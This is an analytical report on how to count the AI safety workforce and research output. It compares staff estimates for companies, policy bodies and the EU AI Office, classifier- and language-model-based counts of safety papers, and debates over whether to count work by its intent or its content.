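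The rule counts only people who work on safety full-time, so it clearly excludes an engineer who spends two days a week on it. But as Mentat points out, it doesn't define what counts as a safety role. That might include alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, trust and safety, or policy, and a company could have a large team in one of these areas and almost nobody in another.

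McAleese's lists include 25 FTEs at OpenAI, 15 of them technical and 10 in governance. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain a jump from 25 to 200. Olson's figure may include people who protect OpenAI's current products, whom McAleese would have left out. McAleese's count may also have been too low, as his readers suspected of his counts for other companies.

One copy of McAleese's lists has about 105 FTEs at the four companies combined, with none at xAI. Replacing those 105 with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's total for the whole field from 1,100 to nearly 1,400, and about two thirds of that increase would come from OpenAI alone.

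## Policy, advocacy, field-building and operations staff

Researchers are fairly easy to find because they sign papers and appear on team pages. Lawyers, campaigners, event organizers and bookkeepers are much harder to find, and estimators disagree about whether to include them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring, says the field still lacks a reliable 2026 headcount across all these roles. The latest good estimate its author could find was Hilton's, from 2023.

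The 2025 count of 1,100 FTEs has a separate list for non-technical work, but it sorts organizations rather than individual jobs. One copy of the list puts 223 FTEs under governance, 161 under research, 79 under advocacy, and most of the remaining 26 under forecasting. The list has no category for operations or field-building, so people who do that work are either missing or counted in another category.

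### Governance researchers

Governance researchers study how laws, standards and institutions could reduce the risks of AI. Sources use the word "research" inconsistently. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that in documents about hiring it usually means technical research but sometimes includes legal and policy research. In the 2025 count, the 161 FTEs under "research" include 15 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. The same count lists the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, under governance.

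According to the 2025 count, more than 300 researchers tag themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. The tag could apply to a specialist in corporate data rules as well as someone who studies treaties on superintelligence. Paper counts don't help much either, because some leave out policy papers.

Many governance researchers work at places that study technology in general, so the estimator has to guess what share of the work to admit. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, is a good example. If the estimator admits only the quarter of its work that a staff member considered relevant to governing very powerful AI, its entry of 25 FTEs shrinks by

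25 − (25 × 0.25) = 25 − 6.25 = 18.75 FTEs

That is only about 4% of the non-technical list, but the same staff member expected a similar problem with other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. If a quarter were also the right share for that institute (15 FTEs), the AI Now Institute (15) and CSET (20), then together with the center's entry they would fall from 75 FTEs to about 19, and the non-technical list would shrink by more than a tenth. These figures are only illustrative, because the quarter is one insider's guess about one center.

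Even the remaining 6.25 FTEs are hard to classify. They include a group that mainly does technical evaluation and benchmarking and then advises policymakers on the results, so some of these FTEs arguably belong on the technical list. A broad definition would probably keep most of the original 25, but it might exclude a scholar who studies robots in fiction.

### Advocates, lobbyists and compliance staff

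Advocates try to change what governments and companies do, but an estimator can't easily use their results to decide whether to count them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a grantmaker's view that feedback in policy work is weak and slow, and that advocates themselves often disagree about which of their actions helped. The estimator is left with advocates' stated aims, which clearly include a campaigner who asks for a safety law and exclude a lobbyist whom a company pays to weaken it. A company lobbyist who supports the law but wants different wording is much harder to place.

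Corporate compliance teams often have split duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must keep a copyright policy. Those whose models may pose systemic risks must also address dangers such as biological threats and loss of control (Politis, 2026, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). One lawyer may handle both duties, and a narrow count would include only the hours spent on catastrophic risks.

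Outsiders can rarely see how many hours AI company staff spend on governance work. One copy of the 2025 count lists 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no governance entry for Anthropic. However, Anthropic has a detailed policy on catastrophic risks, which its staff have to write and apply.

### Field-builders and grantmakers

Field-builders recruit and train people for AI safety and put them in touch with each other. 80,000 Hours also counts grantmakers, podcasters and managers of technical researchers as field-builders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats grantmakers separately and discusses research managers under technical work. The same manager could therefore be counted as research or support staff, depending on the source.

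Grantmakers are the easiest of these people to count, because few foundations fund AI safety. The review cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, of 30 to 60 worldwide, which is a twofold range even for such a small group. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The technical total already includes some field-builders. The 2025 count lists MATS, a research training program, at 20 FTEs, and the shared workspaces Constellation and LISA at 18 and 10. All three are examples of field-building according to 80,000 Hours, but their 48 FTEs make up about 8% of the technical list. Some of these people may also do research. One copy of the lists has no entry for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

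People also use the phrase "AI safety role" loosely. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now work full-time in such roles, while the whole field had just over a thousand people in 2025. Unless those people make up most of the field, the first figure must use a broader definition than the second, or the field must have grown very quickly since then.

### Operations staff and the estimate of 770

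Operations staff manage contracts, payroll, recruitment, events and office systems. Their work overlaps with field-building, since someone who organizes a fellowship does both. Some operations work, such as accounting, requires little knowledge of AI safety, so an accountant may not think of the job as AI safety work, even at an organization that works only on AI safety.

Hilton tried to estimate the number of people in all complementary roles together. He divided the number of researchers by the number of staff in 2022 for each relevant organization in the AI Watch database that had enough data on its researchers. He then used the average of these ratios to estimate the number of support staff across the field. He expressed his uncertainty by assuming that the ratio followed a normal distribution and that staff numbers followed a lognormal one, which has a long tail of high values. His mean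 estimate was 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

Small differences in the ratio matter a great deal. If researchers make up a share r of an organization's staff, then

support staff per researcher = (1 − r) / r

If researchers make up 90% of staff, 400 researchers imply about 44 support staff. A share of 50% implies 400, and a share of 25% implies 1,200. Averaging the ratios adds another difficulty because it gives each organization the same weight, whatever its size. For example, if one group has two people, both researchers, and a laboratory has 30 researchers among its 100 people, the average of their ratios is 65%, but researchers make up only 31% of their combined staff.

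Hilton's estimate of 770 support staff is better read as a placeholder than as a measurement, because its interval is so wide. The top is more than 1,000 times the bottom, compared with five times for his estimate of direct workers. The low end would mean that almost everybody in the field did direct work, which can't be literally true, since BlueDot alone now has a team of seven. The high end would mean about six support workers for each direct worker. The width of the interval suggests that the records contained very little information about support staff, and Hilton thought any errors in his method were small compared with the uncertainty in the data.

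### Government institutes

Government bodies employ all of these kinds of staff, often in the same building. The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, is a good test case because it has several recent staff figures. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Commission told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. A Commission web page gives a total of more than 125.

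In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, probably the same safety unit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times figure of about 40. Politis reported 71 people in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined.

A narrow count would start with the roughly 36 to 40 people in the safety unit, which deals with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and add part of the compliance unit. A broad count could include most of the 71 but should leave out many of the office's other staff, because the office also promotes AI innovation in Europe. The 2025 count listed 50 FTEs for the office, which matches none of these groups, though the office may have been smaller then.

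Unit membership is also a poor guide to what people do. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 posts for 2027, subject to budget, and does not specify which of the two units each recruit will join. The table shows how four counting rules would treat the advertised jobs.

| Job | Research only | Direct work on catastrophic risk | Direct work on any harm | Any harm, plus support |
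|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Yes, if developing evaluations | Depends on the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Legal officer | No | Depends on the case | Yes | Yes |
| Operations specialist | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paralegal | No | No | Disputed | Yes |

The paralegal is a disputed case because the job includes reviewing evidence for investigations as well as filing documents.

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a headcount only for its technical staff. DSIT (2026), the government's science and technology department, reported that this group had grown to over 100. Nearly all of them could count under a broad rule, and those who study severe risks would count under a narrow one. The institute's website also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams but doesn't give their size. The institute presumably knows it, because it has to separate technical from other recruits when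 hiring. Technical staff can be of almost any nationality, while other recruits must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The 2025 count used a guess of 50 technical and 25 governance FTEs for the institute.

Ordinary civil servants are harder still to count. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from February 2024, the minister Bhatti (2024) said that 10 officials worked in the central team responsible for the government's register of AI risks. They belonged to a wider group of roughly 200, which included the institute and teams for regulation, British AI capability and international engagement. An official in the international engagement team who spends one week in four preparing a safety summit would count as a quarter of an FTE. Multiplying the 200 by a guessed average share of time spent on safety would give a total that depended almost entirely on the guess.

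### Whether support staff belong in the total

People who want to include support staff point out that research depends on them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a good head of operations may allow an organization to hire several more researchers. 80,000 Hours calculates that if BlueDot's courses made nearly 1,000 people each about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's team of seven would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

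The argument against a combined total is that it hides how few people do the research. Hilton's 400 people doing direct work and 770 others add up to 1,170. A funder who heard only that total could easily think there was nearly three times as much direct work as there is.

The multiplier argument is a good reason to consider a career in field-building, but it concerns how much a job achieves, not how many people do the work. The people BlueDot helped into research jobs can also be counted themselves. Still, leaving out support staff altogether would hide a possible shortage from people choosing between research and support work. Two field-building organizations cited by 80,000 Hours expect programs to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 others.

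Official research statistics avoid the dispute by reporting the groups separately. The OECD's Frascati Manual divides research and development personnel into three categories:

- **Researchers** create new knowledge. Managers who plan the scientific side of the work belong here too.
- **Technicians** carry out technical tasks, normally under researchers' supervision.
- **Other supporting staff** include the clerks, secretaries and administrators who serve research projects directly.

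The manual counts people by what they do, not by their job titles or degrees. If someone spends less than a tenth of the year (about 20 working days) on research, it recommends checking whether they contribute enough to count. That would be a sensible threshold for civil servants with split duties.

Under the manual's rules for support staff, an accountant who works for a single research team counts, but a central accounting department that serves many teams does not. In AI safety, this would include the bookkeeper of a small alignment nonprofit but exclude someone who does the same work in Google's finance department. Campaigners and independent grantmakers fit none of the manual's three categories because their organizations may do no research, so an estimator who adopts these rules needs a separate one for them.

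## Counting papers with a written definition

Papers are easier to sort than people, because someone who counts staff has to guess from team pages what each person does. Most papers have a title and an abstract, so software can check tens of thousands of them against the same written definition. Four recent studies have counted AI safety papers this way, and their totals range from about 2,200 to about 56,000.

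The studies follow roughly the same steps. The researchers choose a corpus, the set of papers to search, and write a definition, usually with rules for borderline cases. People or software then label each paper as inside or outside the definition. The researchers check some of the labels against human judgment or another model, then count the papers that meet the definition.

Any of these steps can exclude a paper. Suppose someone writes a paper on making an image classifier cope better with blurry photographs. If it appears at a workshop, a corpus of main-conference papers won't contain it. If a corpus does contain it, the paper would count under a definition that includes robustness, but not under one limited to highly capable systems. And if the researchers search for keywords first and the abstract has none of them, they will never compare the paper with the definition.

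### A broad definition and a trained classifier

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with CSET, has the broadest definition of the four. It counts research focused on making sure deployed AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects". ETO calls this definition "broad by design", meant to capture most of what informed people might mean by AI safety.

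The definition comes with a list of examples. ETO ordinarily counts papers on robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It also counts papers on testing systems where people use them, and on governance measures or user training that could reduce side effects. It ordinarily leaves out philosophical arguments about what fairness is, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and research agendas. So it would probably exclude Casper and Mindermann's document on research priorities, even though that document is entirely about AI safety. It also leaves out studies of AI safety research, such as the four counts in this section.

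The side effects have to follow directly from what the system does. A paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilize some governments does not count, and public policy papers are generally less likely to qualify. When a developer's intentions are unclear, ETO assumes that nobody wants a self-driving car to kill people or a credit-scoring program to discriminate illegally. The hiring-bias audit and the self-driving car from the earlier table would therefore count, while the compute-governance paper probably would not.

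ETO's *Documentation* explains how ETO turned this definition into a classifier. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one by hand. They then wrote 83 simple rules, each giving a rough guess about whether an article was relevant. Most of the rules were based on particular words, venues or dates, and 14 were based on which cluster of similar articles a paper belonged to. Software combined the guesses into "weak" labels, any one of which may be wrong. ETO could also use this method on articles that nobody had labeled, and added 15,000 of those. It trained the final classifier on the weak labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in a corpus of more than 280 million scholarly works.

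In a test on hand-labeled articles, 73.1% of those the classifier marked as safety were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the true safety articles (its recall). For every 100 true safety articles, it would find about 80 and wrongly add about 29, for a total of 109. That total would be only 9% too high, even though more than a quarter of the articles in it didn't belong.

That calculation is right only if safety papers are as common in the whole literature as in the test set, which is unlikely because ETO drew some of the test articles from safety-related conferences and workshops. Imagine a classifier that finds 80% of safety papers and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 300 of 1,000 papers are about safety, it flags 240 correctly and 7 wrongly. If only 20 are, it flags 16 correctly and about 10 wrongly, for a total of 26, which is 30% too high. ETO warns that its model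 sometimes produces false positives and that its figures are estimates.

The current edition of ETO's online Research Almanac covers 2019 to 2024 and gives totals by country. It lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organization, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one, or 12%. Both pairs of figures imply nearly the same world total:

11,829 / 0.21 ≈ 56,300

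6,772 / 0.12 ≈ 56,400

Earlier editions had lower totals. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The three totals don't form a growth curve, because each six-year period shares five years with the next and the data changed. In the 2018 to 2023 edition, 30% of the articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. The newer figure is 11,829, even though American output was growing. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition uses more accurate data on authors' affiliations. This is the most likely reason for the drop.

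The list of companies shows how broad the definition is. Robert Bosch, a German firm best known for car parts and household appliances, ranks eighth with 93 articles, ahead of Nvidia. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

### Three counts of conference papers

The other three studies cover only conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their peer-reviewed work. They also use language models to apply the definition instead of training their own classifiers.

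A tracker that went online in 2026 covers three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 onward. A language model sorted the 55,794 accepted papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class, which is meant for misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems, received 2,328 papers, or 4.2%. The tracker's creators publish the model's reasoning for every paper so that anyone can dispute a classification. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed with one another, so the tracker cannot provide a count under the narrow definition.

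Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including some workshop papers and demonstrations. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. Several of the safety keywords, such as "testing" and "validation", also appear in papers unrelated to safety. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled by hand, the keywords matched about 91% of the safety papers, but the false-positive rate was 41%. The 91% may be too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

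They therefore used a language model as a second filter, to judge whether each remaining paper's main contribution was in AI safety or AI ethics. This reduced the 11,831 papers to 6,442. The model's instructions describe safety as technical work on making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. The instructions exclude protection against traditional cyberattacks, as well as surveys and datasets that contribute nothing new to either field. The second filter can remove papers that the keywords wrongly included, but it can't recover papers that the keywords missed.

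The filters removed few papers from specialist conferences. At AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, 535 of 583 papers passed both filters, compared with 1,038 of 15,407 at NeurIPS. Roytburg and Miller first released the study in December 2025, and the IASEAI conference published it in its proceedings in July 2026.

Silva and Oduro searched 69,290 main-conference papers from ten conferences in the same years. They define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They deliberately kept this definition close to the one in companies' frontier frameworks. They put work on the robustness or explainability of more limited systems in a separate reliability class, so that ordinary gains in reliability don't count as safety.

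Their language model first screened titles and abstracts, with instructions to keep doubtful papers, and kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers. An updated version of the model then rated whether safety or ethics was a side note in each paper, an equal goal alongside another, or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the side notes, which reduced the safety total by 31% to 2,182 papers and left 4,226 ethics papers.

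Rules for borderline cases matter just as much. Silva and Oduro count interpretability research as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even if the researchers studied a toy model. They count explanations meant for people affected by a decision as ethics. Interpretability accounts for 761 of the 2,182 safety papers, so a single rule that moved them all to the reliability class would cut the safety total to 1,421. Silva and Oduro also count privacy-preserving machine learning as ethics, while ETO mostly leaves it out.

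| Study | Papers searched | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI research | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Conference tracker | 55,794 | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 | 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed papers |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

ETO's share is a rough calculation. ETO reports nearly 200,000 AI papers on medicine, about a tenth of English-language AI research, which implies around 2 million AI papers in all.

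The definitions differ more than the shares do. ETO's share is low partly because its corpus includes all kinds of AI research, most of which doesn't appear at these conferences. The tracker's 4.2% is higher than Silva and Oduro's 3.1% mostly because the tracker includes 2026, when safety made up 8.3% of accepted papers. For 2020 to 2025, the tracker counts 1,320 safety papers out of 41,114, or 3.2%. This close match is only weak confirmation, since both studies sort papers into nearly the same four classes and use models from DeepSeek.

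### The same papers under two definitions

Comparing totals can't show whether two studies picked the same papers, so Silva and Oduro looked up Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own data. Of those papers, 5,446 came from conferences that both studies covered, and they matched 4,317 by title, conference and year. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's first screening had classified the matched papers.

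| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Roytburg and Miller classify 1,882 papers as safety. Of these, Silva and Oduro classify only about 514 as safety, about 583 as reliability, 604 as general machine learning and 181 as ethics. The second stage would reduce the 514 further.

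Roytburg and Miller define safety to include robustness, uncertainty and the formal verification of AI systems, while Silva and Oduro put most of this work in a separate reliability class. They suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition add this class to safety, which would raise the overlap from 27.3% to 58.3%.

The 604 papers in general machine learning are harder to explain. Silva and Oduro say these papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense. One example is conservative reinforcement learning, which trains a system to be cautious about actions that are rare in its data. But Roytburg and Miller's second filter was supposed to remove papers that only sounded relevant, so they may have included some of the 604 by mistake, even under their own definition. Silva and Oduro may have wrongly excluded others. They found no wrongly excluded papers when they checked their screening,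 but the check included only 100 papers from the general class.

The ethics labels agree much better because "ethics" means much the same thing in both studies, namely work on bias, fairness, accountability and privacy. The vocabulary is also more distinctive. Unfair treatment of a social group is usually explicit in an abstract, whereas "alignment" can mean giving an AI system the right goals or lining up two images. Many ethics papers also appear at conferences devoted to the subject, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. The two studies agreed on 96.6% of the matched papers from FAccT but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS.

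The comparison starts from papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it can't show how many of Silva and Oduro's safety papers Roytburg and Miller left out.

### How consistently the labels apply

Two labelers who share a definition can still disagree about a paper. Silva and Oduro had a second language model, from a different family, repeat both stages on samples of their papers, and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

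The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep or drop a paper in the first screening, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to the paper, but kappa was only 0.46. Most of the screened papers pass this second test, so the models would often agree by chance, which kappa corrects for.

These figures also suggest that the second model was more lenient. A kappa of 0.46 requires a chance agreement of about 72%:

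(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

The first model confirmed 77% of the screened papers. The second must have confirmed roughly 90% for chance agreement to reach 72%, which would have produced about 7,500 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408. One of the researchers reviewed 34 papers that the models had classified differently on centrality, and agreed with the first model on 29 of them. This supports the lower total reasonably well, though the reviewer had also helped write the definition.

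Other researchers at CSET independently labeled 256 of the articles that ETO had already labeled, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. If each side had marked a third of the articles as safety, they would have agreed on 56% by chance alone, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.44. So the written definition may have been about as hard for specialists to apply as the test of centrality was for the two models.

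Roytburg and Miller report a much higher kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of their language model's decisions. The two gave the same answer on 111 of the 120, or exactly 0.925, so the figure looks like plain agreement with no correction for chance, and the real kappa would be lower. The model's decisions matched one person's in 109 cases and the other's in 113.

High agreement of this kind means that the instructions are clear, but other researchers may still disagree with the definition, as the matched comparison shows.

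### Papers from outside the known organizations

Paper counts can also test the method of counting people by listing organizations. The tracker's creators searched the full text of its safety papers for links to known safety organizations, training programs and funders in the authors' affiliations or the acknowledgments. They could retrieve 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026. Only 150 of these, about 16%, had such a link, compared with 5 out of 9 in 2019.

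About five in six of the 2026 papers that met the tracker's definition came from people with no visible connection to the organizations an estimator would think to look up, which is a serious problem for counts based on lists of organizations. A typical case might be a university group that publishes one paper on jailbreaks and ten on other subjects. McAleese's readers had suspected that his count missed such people.

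The search covered only a fixed list of organizations, the first page of each paper and the start of the acknowledgments, so it missed some affiliations, around 10% by its creators' estimate. Allowing for that would raise the 150 to about 167, which is still less than a fifth.

This doesn't mean the field has six times as many people as McAleese counted. Many authors write one safety paper and then go back to other work. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 16,126 of the 20,690 authors, or 78%, had only one paper on safety or ethics. Most of them would each add only a small fraction to a count in FTEs. The organizations on McAleese's lists also employ policy staff and campaigners who would never submit a paper to a machine-learning conference. But the tracker's figure does show that the missing group is large enough to need its own line in an estimate, like the allowance Hilton made for academics.

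Even for papers with a link, the ranking of organizations depends on how the estimator assigns credit. If only the organization that led a paper gets credit, the training program MATS comes first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind has 42. If every organization with an affiliated author gets credit, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

### Work that never becomes a conference paper

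Much AI safety research appears first, or only, as a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out because they haven't been reviewed, many later become conference papers and would count twice, and there are too many to search completely. ETO's total is so much larger partly because it includes preprints, though it removes duplicates.

The conferences in the tracker accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, so most papers submitted to them don't count either, unless another conference in the corpus accepts them. Silva and Oduro also exclude journals, workshops and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. For example, a paper that introduces a new test of dangerous capabilities isn't counted if it is published in one of those tracks.

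All four counts leave out blog posts, so someone who works full-time on preventing catastrophe but publishes only on the Alignment Forum would not add to any of them. This probably affects some topics more than others. AI control, which is research on keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, accounts for 9 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers and 2 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182. Conference papers alone can't show whether few people work on control or whether those who do publish elsewhere.

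Unpublished work at companies is the hardest to estimate. When an engineer tests an unreleased model and reports the results to colleagues, that work does not appear in any of these corpora. Olson counted about 200 full-time safety staff at OpenAI in 2026, while the tracker lists 74 safety papers with an OpenAI author over eight years. The two figures are based on different definitions, but many of those 200 people probably publish little or nothing.

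ETO counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, so it leaves out research published only in Chinese and may underestimate China's share, which it puts at 12%.

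## Judging work by its intent or by its content

Two people can agree on which harms matter and still count different work if one uses an intent-based criterion (why people do the work) and the other a content-based one (what the work is about or achieves, whatever the motive). Hilton relied on intent when he left out engineers who hadn't designed their systems mainly for safety research.

Either criterion can go with a narrow or a broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to judge projects on their merits, but even their broad definition covers only research that *aims* to reduce harm.

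### The same people under both criteria

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, and an estimator knows what each of them intends and whether their work will make AI safer.

| | Useful for safety | Not useful for safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended as safety work | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not intended as safety work | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The field has 100 people if the estimator counts those who intend their work to improve AI safety, and 210 if the estimator counts those whose work is useful for it. It has 60 if people must meet both criteria, and 250 if either is enough.

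The 40 well-meaning researchers whose work doesn't help might be studying a kind of failure that future systems turn out not to have. The 150 who help without meaning to might include a statistician who improves methods for spotting unusual inputs because hospitals need them. In reality, this second group could be very large, since most AI researchers don't think of themselves as working on safety, and even a small share of them doing useful work would be a lot of people.

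### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate the size of that group. He thought well-known figures, such as 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate of fewer than 100 people, were too low because they missed useful research by people with other aims. He quoted a spending estimate of $9.09 million that had a footnote excluding anyone who worked on auditing, transparency and similar topics "for other reasons".

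Leech compared these academics with what he called "EA safety". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supported much of the work on existential risk from AI. His label covered independent researchers, specialist institutes, and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Perhaps a third of this work was done at universities, but he assigned it all to EA safety to avoid counting it twice.

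He defined AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). His figure is higher because he didn't require the work to be intended as AI safety, not because he added less severe harms, since his definition is narrow.

To identify academic subfields that do safety work in practice, Leech relied on a taxonomy in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). His examples include corrigibility, which concerns whether people can correct an AI system or switch it off, and parts of algorithmic fairness. He also pointed to robustness and transparency, which help make products better as well as safer. Transparency was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning AGI in a review he cited. However, Critch and Krueger did not argue for any ranking of their research directions, so a subfield's place in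 the taxonomy is weak evidence of how much each researcher in it contributes.

The estimate needs four guesses. C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. The relevant share of academic AI work is then

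SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL) = SL × (C × CS + S)

Leech multiplied this share by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000. He then applied an 80% discount, counting five units of adjacent academic work as one unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI.

To see how this works, take 90,000 academics and invented values of 90% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL:

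SR = 0.10 × (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.0095

90,000 × 0.0095 = 855 academics

855 × 0.20 = 171 after the discount

If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the 171 becomes 17. Leech accepted that academic work would have almost no relevance if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems. His argument depends on what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will carry over to aligning AGI.

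He didn't need a large share to reach his conclusion. His sources for the size of EA safety included 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, only 37 of them full-time as far as he knew, and about 110 researchers in a review of work from 2019. With 100 people in EA safety and 84,000 academics, the relevant share at which academia would contribute just as much is

100 / (84,000 × 0.20) ≈ 0.6%

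Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least on the same order of magnitude as EA safety's. He was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but not in any particular figure, and he warned readers not to trust his model's averages. He considered the estimate conservative because it left out industry, non-technical research and the advantages of universities, such as senior researchers who can train students. But he doubted that the finding changed the priority of AI safety, since even the larger field was tiny next to the investment in capabilities.

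### Objections to the estimate

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If 100 people did that 70%, academia's 30% would equal the work of about 43 such people, which is a 95% discount on the 855 academics in the example above.

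Shlegeris also argued against Leech using Leech's own list of academic work with implications for alignment, which included inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring goals from behavior. Shlegeris counted nine such contributions over two decades, but two from EA safety in 2019 alone that Leech considered more significant. Leech replied that he had only happened across those nine and expected a proper search to find many more. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting people, which he had done because it was easier. He suspected that they also disagreed about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment.

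Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, wondered how much less useful research becomes if the researcher doesn't know about existential risk. He thought the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. With a 98% discount, the share of relevant academics needed to match EA safety rises from 0.6% to about 6%. He argued that if motive matters that much, persuading academics to work on these topics for the right reasons could bring huge gains.

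Todd of 80,000 Hours objected that most problems get indirect help of this kind. Another reader said it would be odd to call animal welfare well covered just because many academics study animals. Leech agreed that the ranking of problems would stay the same if indirect help were uniform across problems, but thought the absolute amount still mattered to people planning their work. He eventually decided that his argument was sound even though his numbers were wrong.

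Leech showed that a count based on intent could miss a lot of useful work. But his result depends heavily on the discount he applied, which neither he nor his critics had measured. The discounted figure is also a poor headcount. In the example, the 171 stands for 855 people whose work Leech's method would value at a fifth of the usual rate, while the 100 are counted in full even if some of them achieve little. Adding the two figures therefore doesn't give 271 people.

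Leech also thought academia might eventually do far more safety work than EA organizations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports instead that AI companies increasingly do this research themselves. Companies leave much of their work unpublished, so the many conference papers from outside the known safety organizations are consistent with that report.

### Why intent might matter

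People's motives affect what they do next. Suppose two researchers develop the same method for detecting unusual inputs, then find it won't work on much more capable systems. The one who wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to drop the method, while the one who wants a better medical scanner can carry on with it. A paper count could reasonably include both papers. But intent is more informative than content for a headcount meant to show how many people will keep working on AI safety.

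Motive can also affect whether safety or capabilities gets more attention in a mixed project. One of Leech's readers argued that almost all EA safety research advances safety more than capabilities, whereas most mainstream research is neutral or advances capabilities more.

Usefulness is very hard to judge from outside. A commenter who worked on AI for radiology believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI models had very little value for understanding how those models work. If so, an estimator who counted the whole topic would mostly be adding work that doesn't help. Even on the simpler question of whether safety is central to a paper, the answers from Silva and Oduro's two language models agreed only moderately.

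### Why content might matter

An estimator can't observe motives. Leech had several times met academics who were interested in aligning AGI but had given no public sign of it. Motives are also often mixed. Someone may write a paper because the problem was interesting, a student needed a project, and the supervisor was worried about advanced AI.

Stated motives are also easy to change. When a funder offers grants for AI safety, a group can add a paragraph about existential risk to a project it had already planned. The number of people who say they work on safety then goes up without any increase in useful work. This can happen even when people make such claims sincerely.

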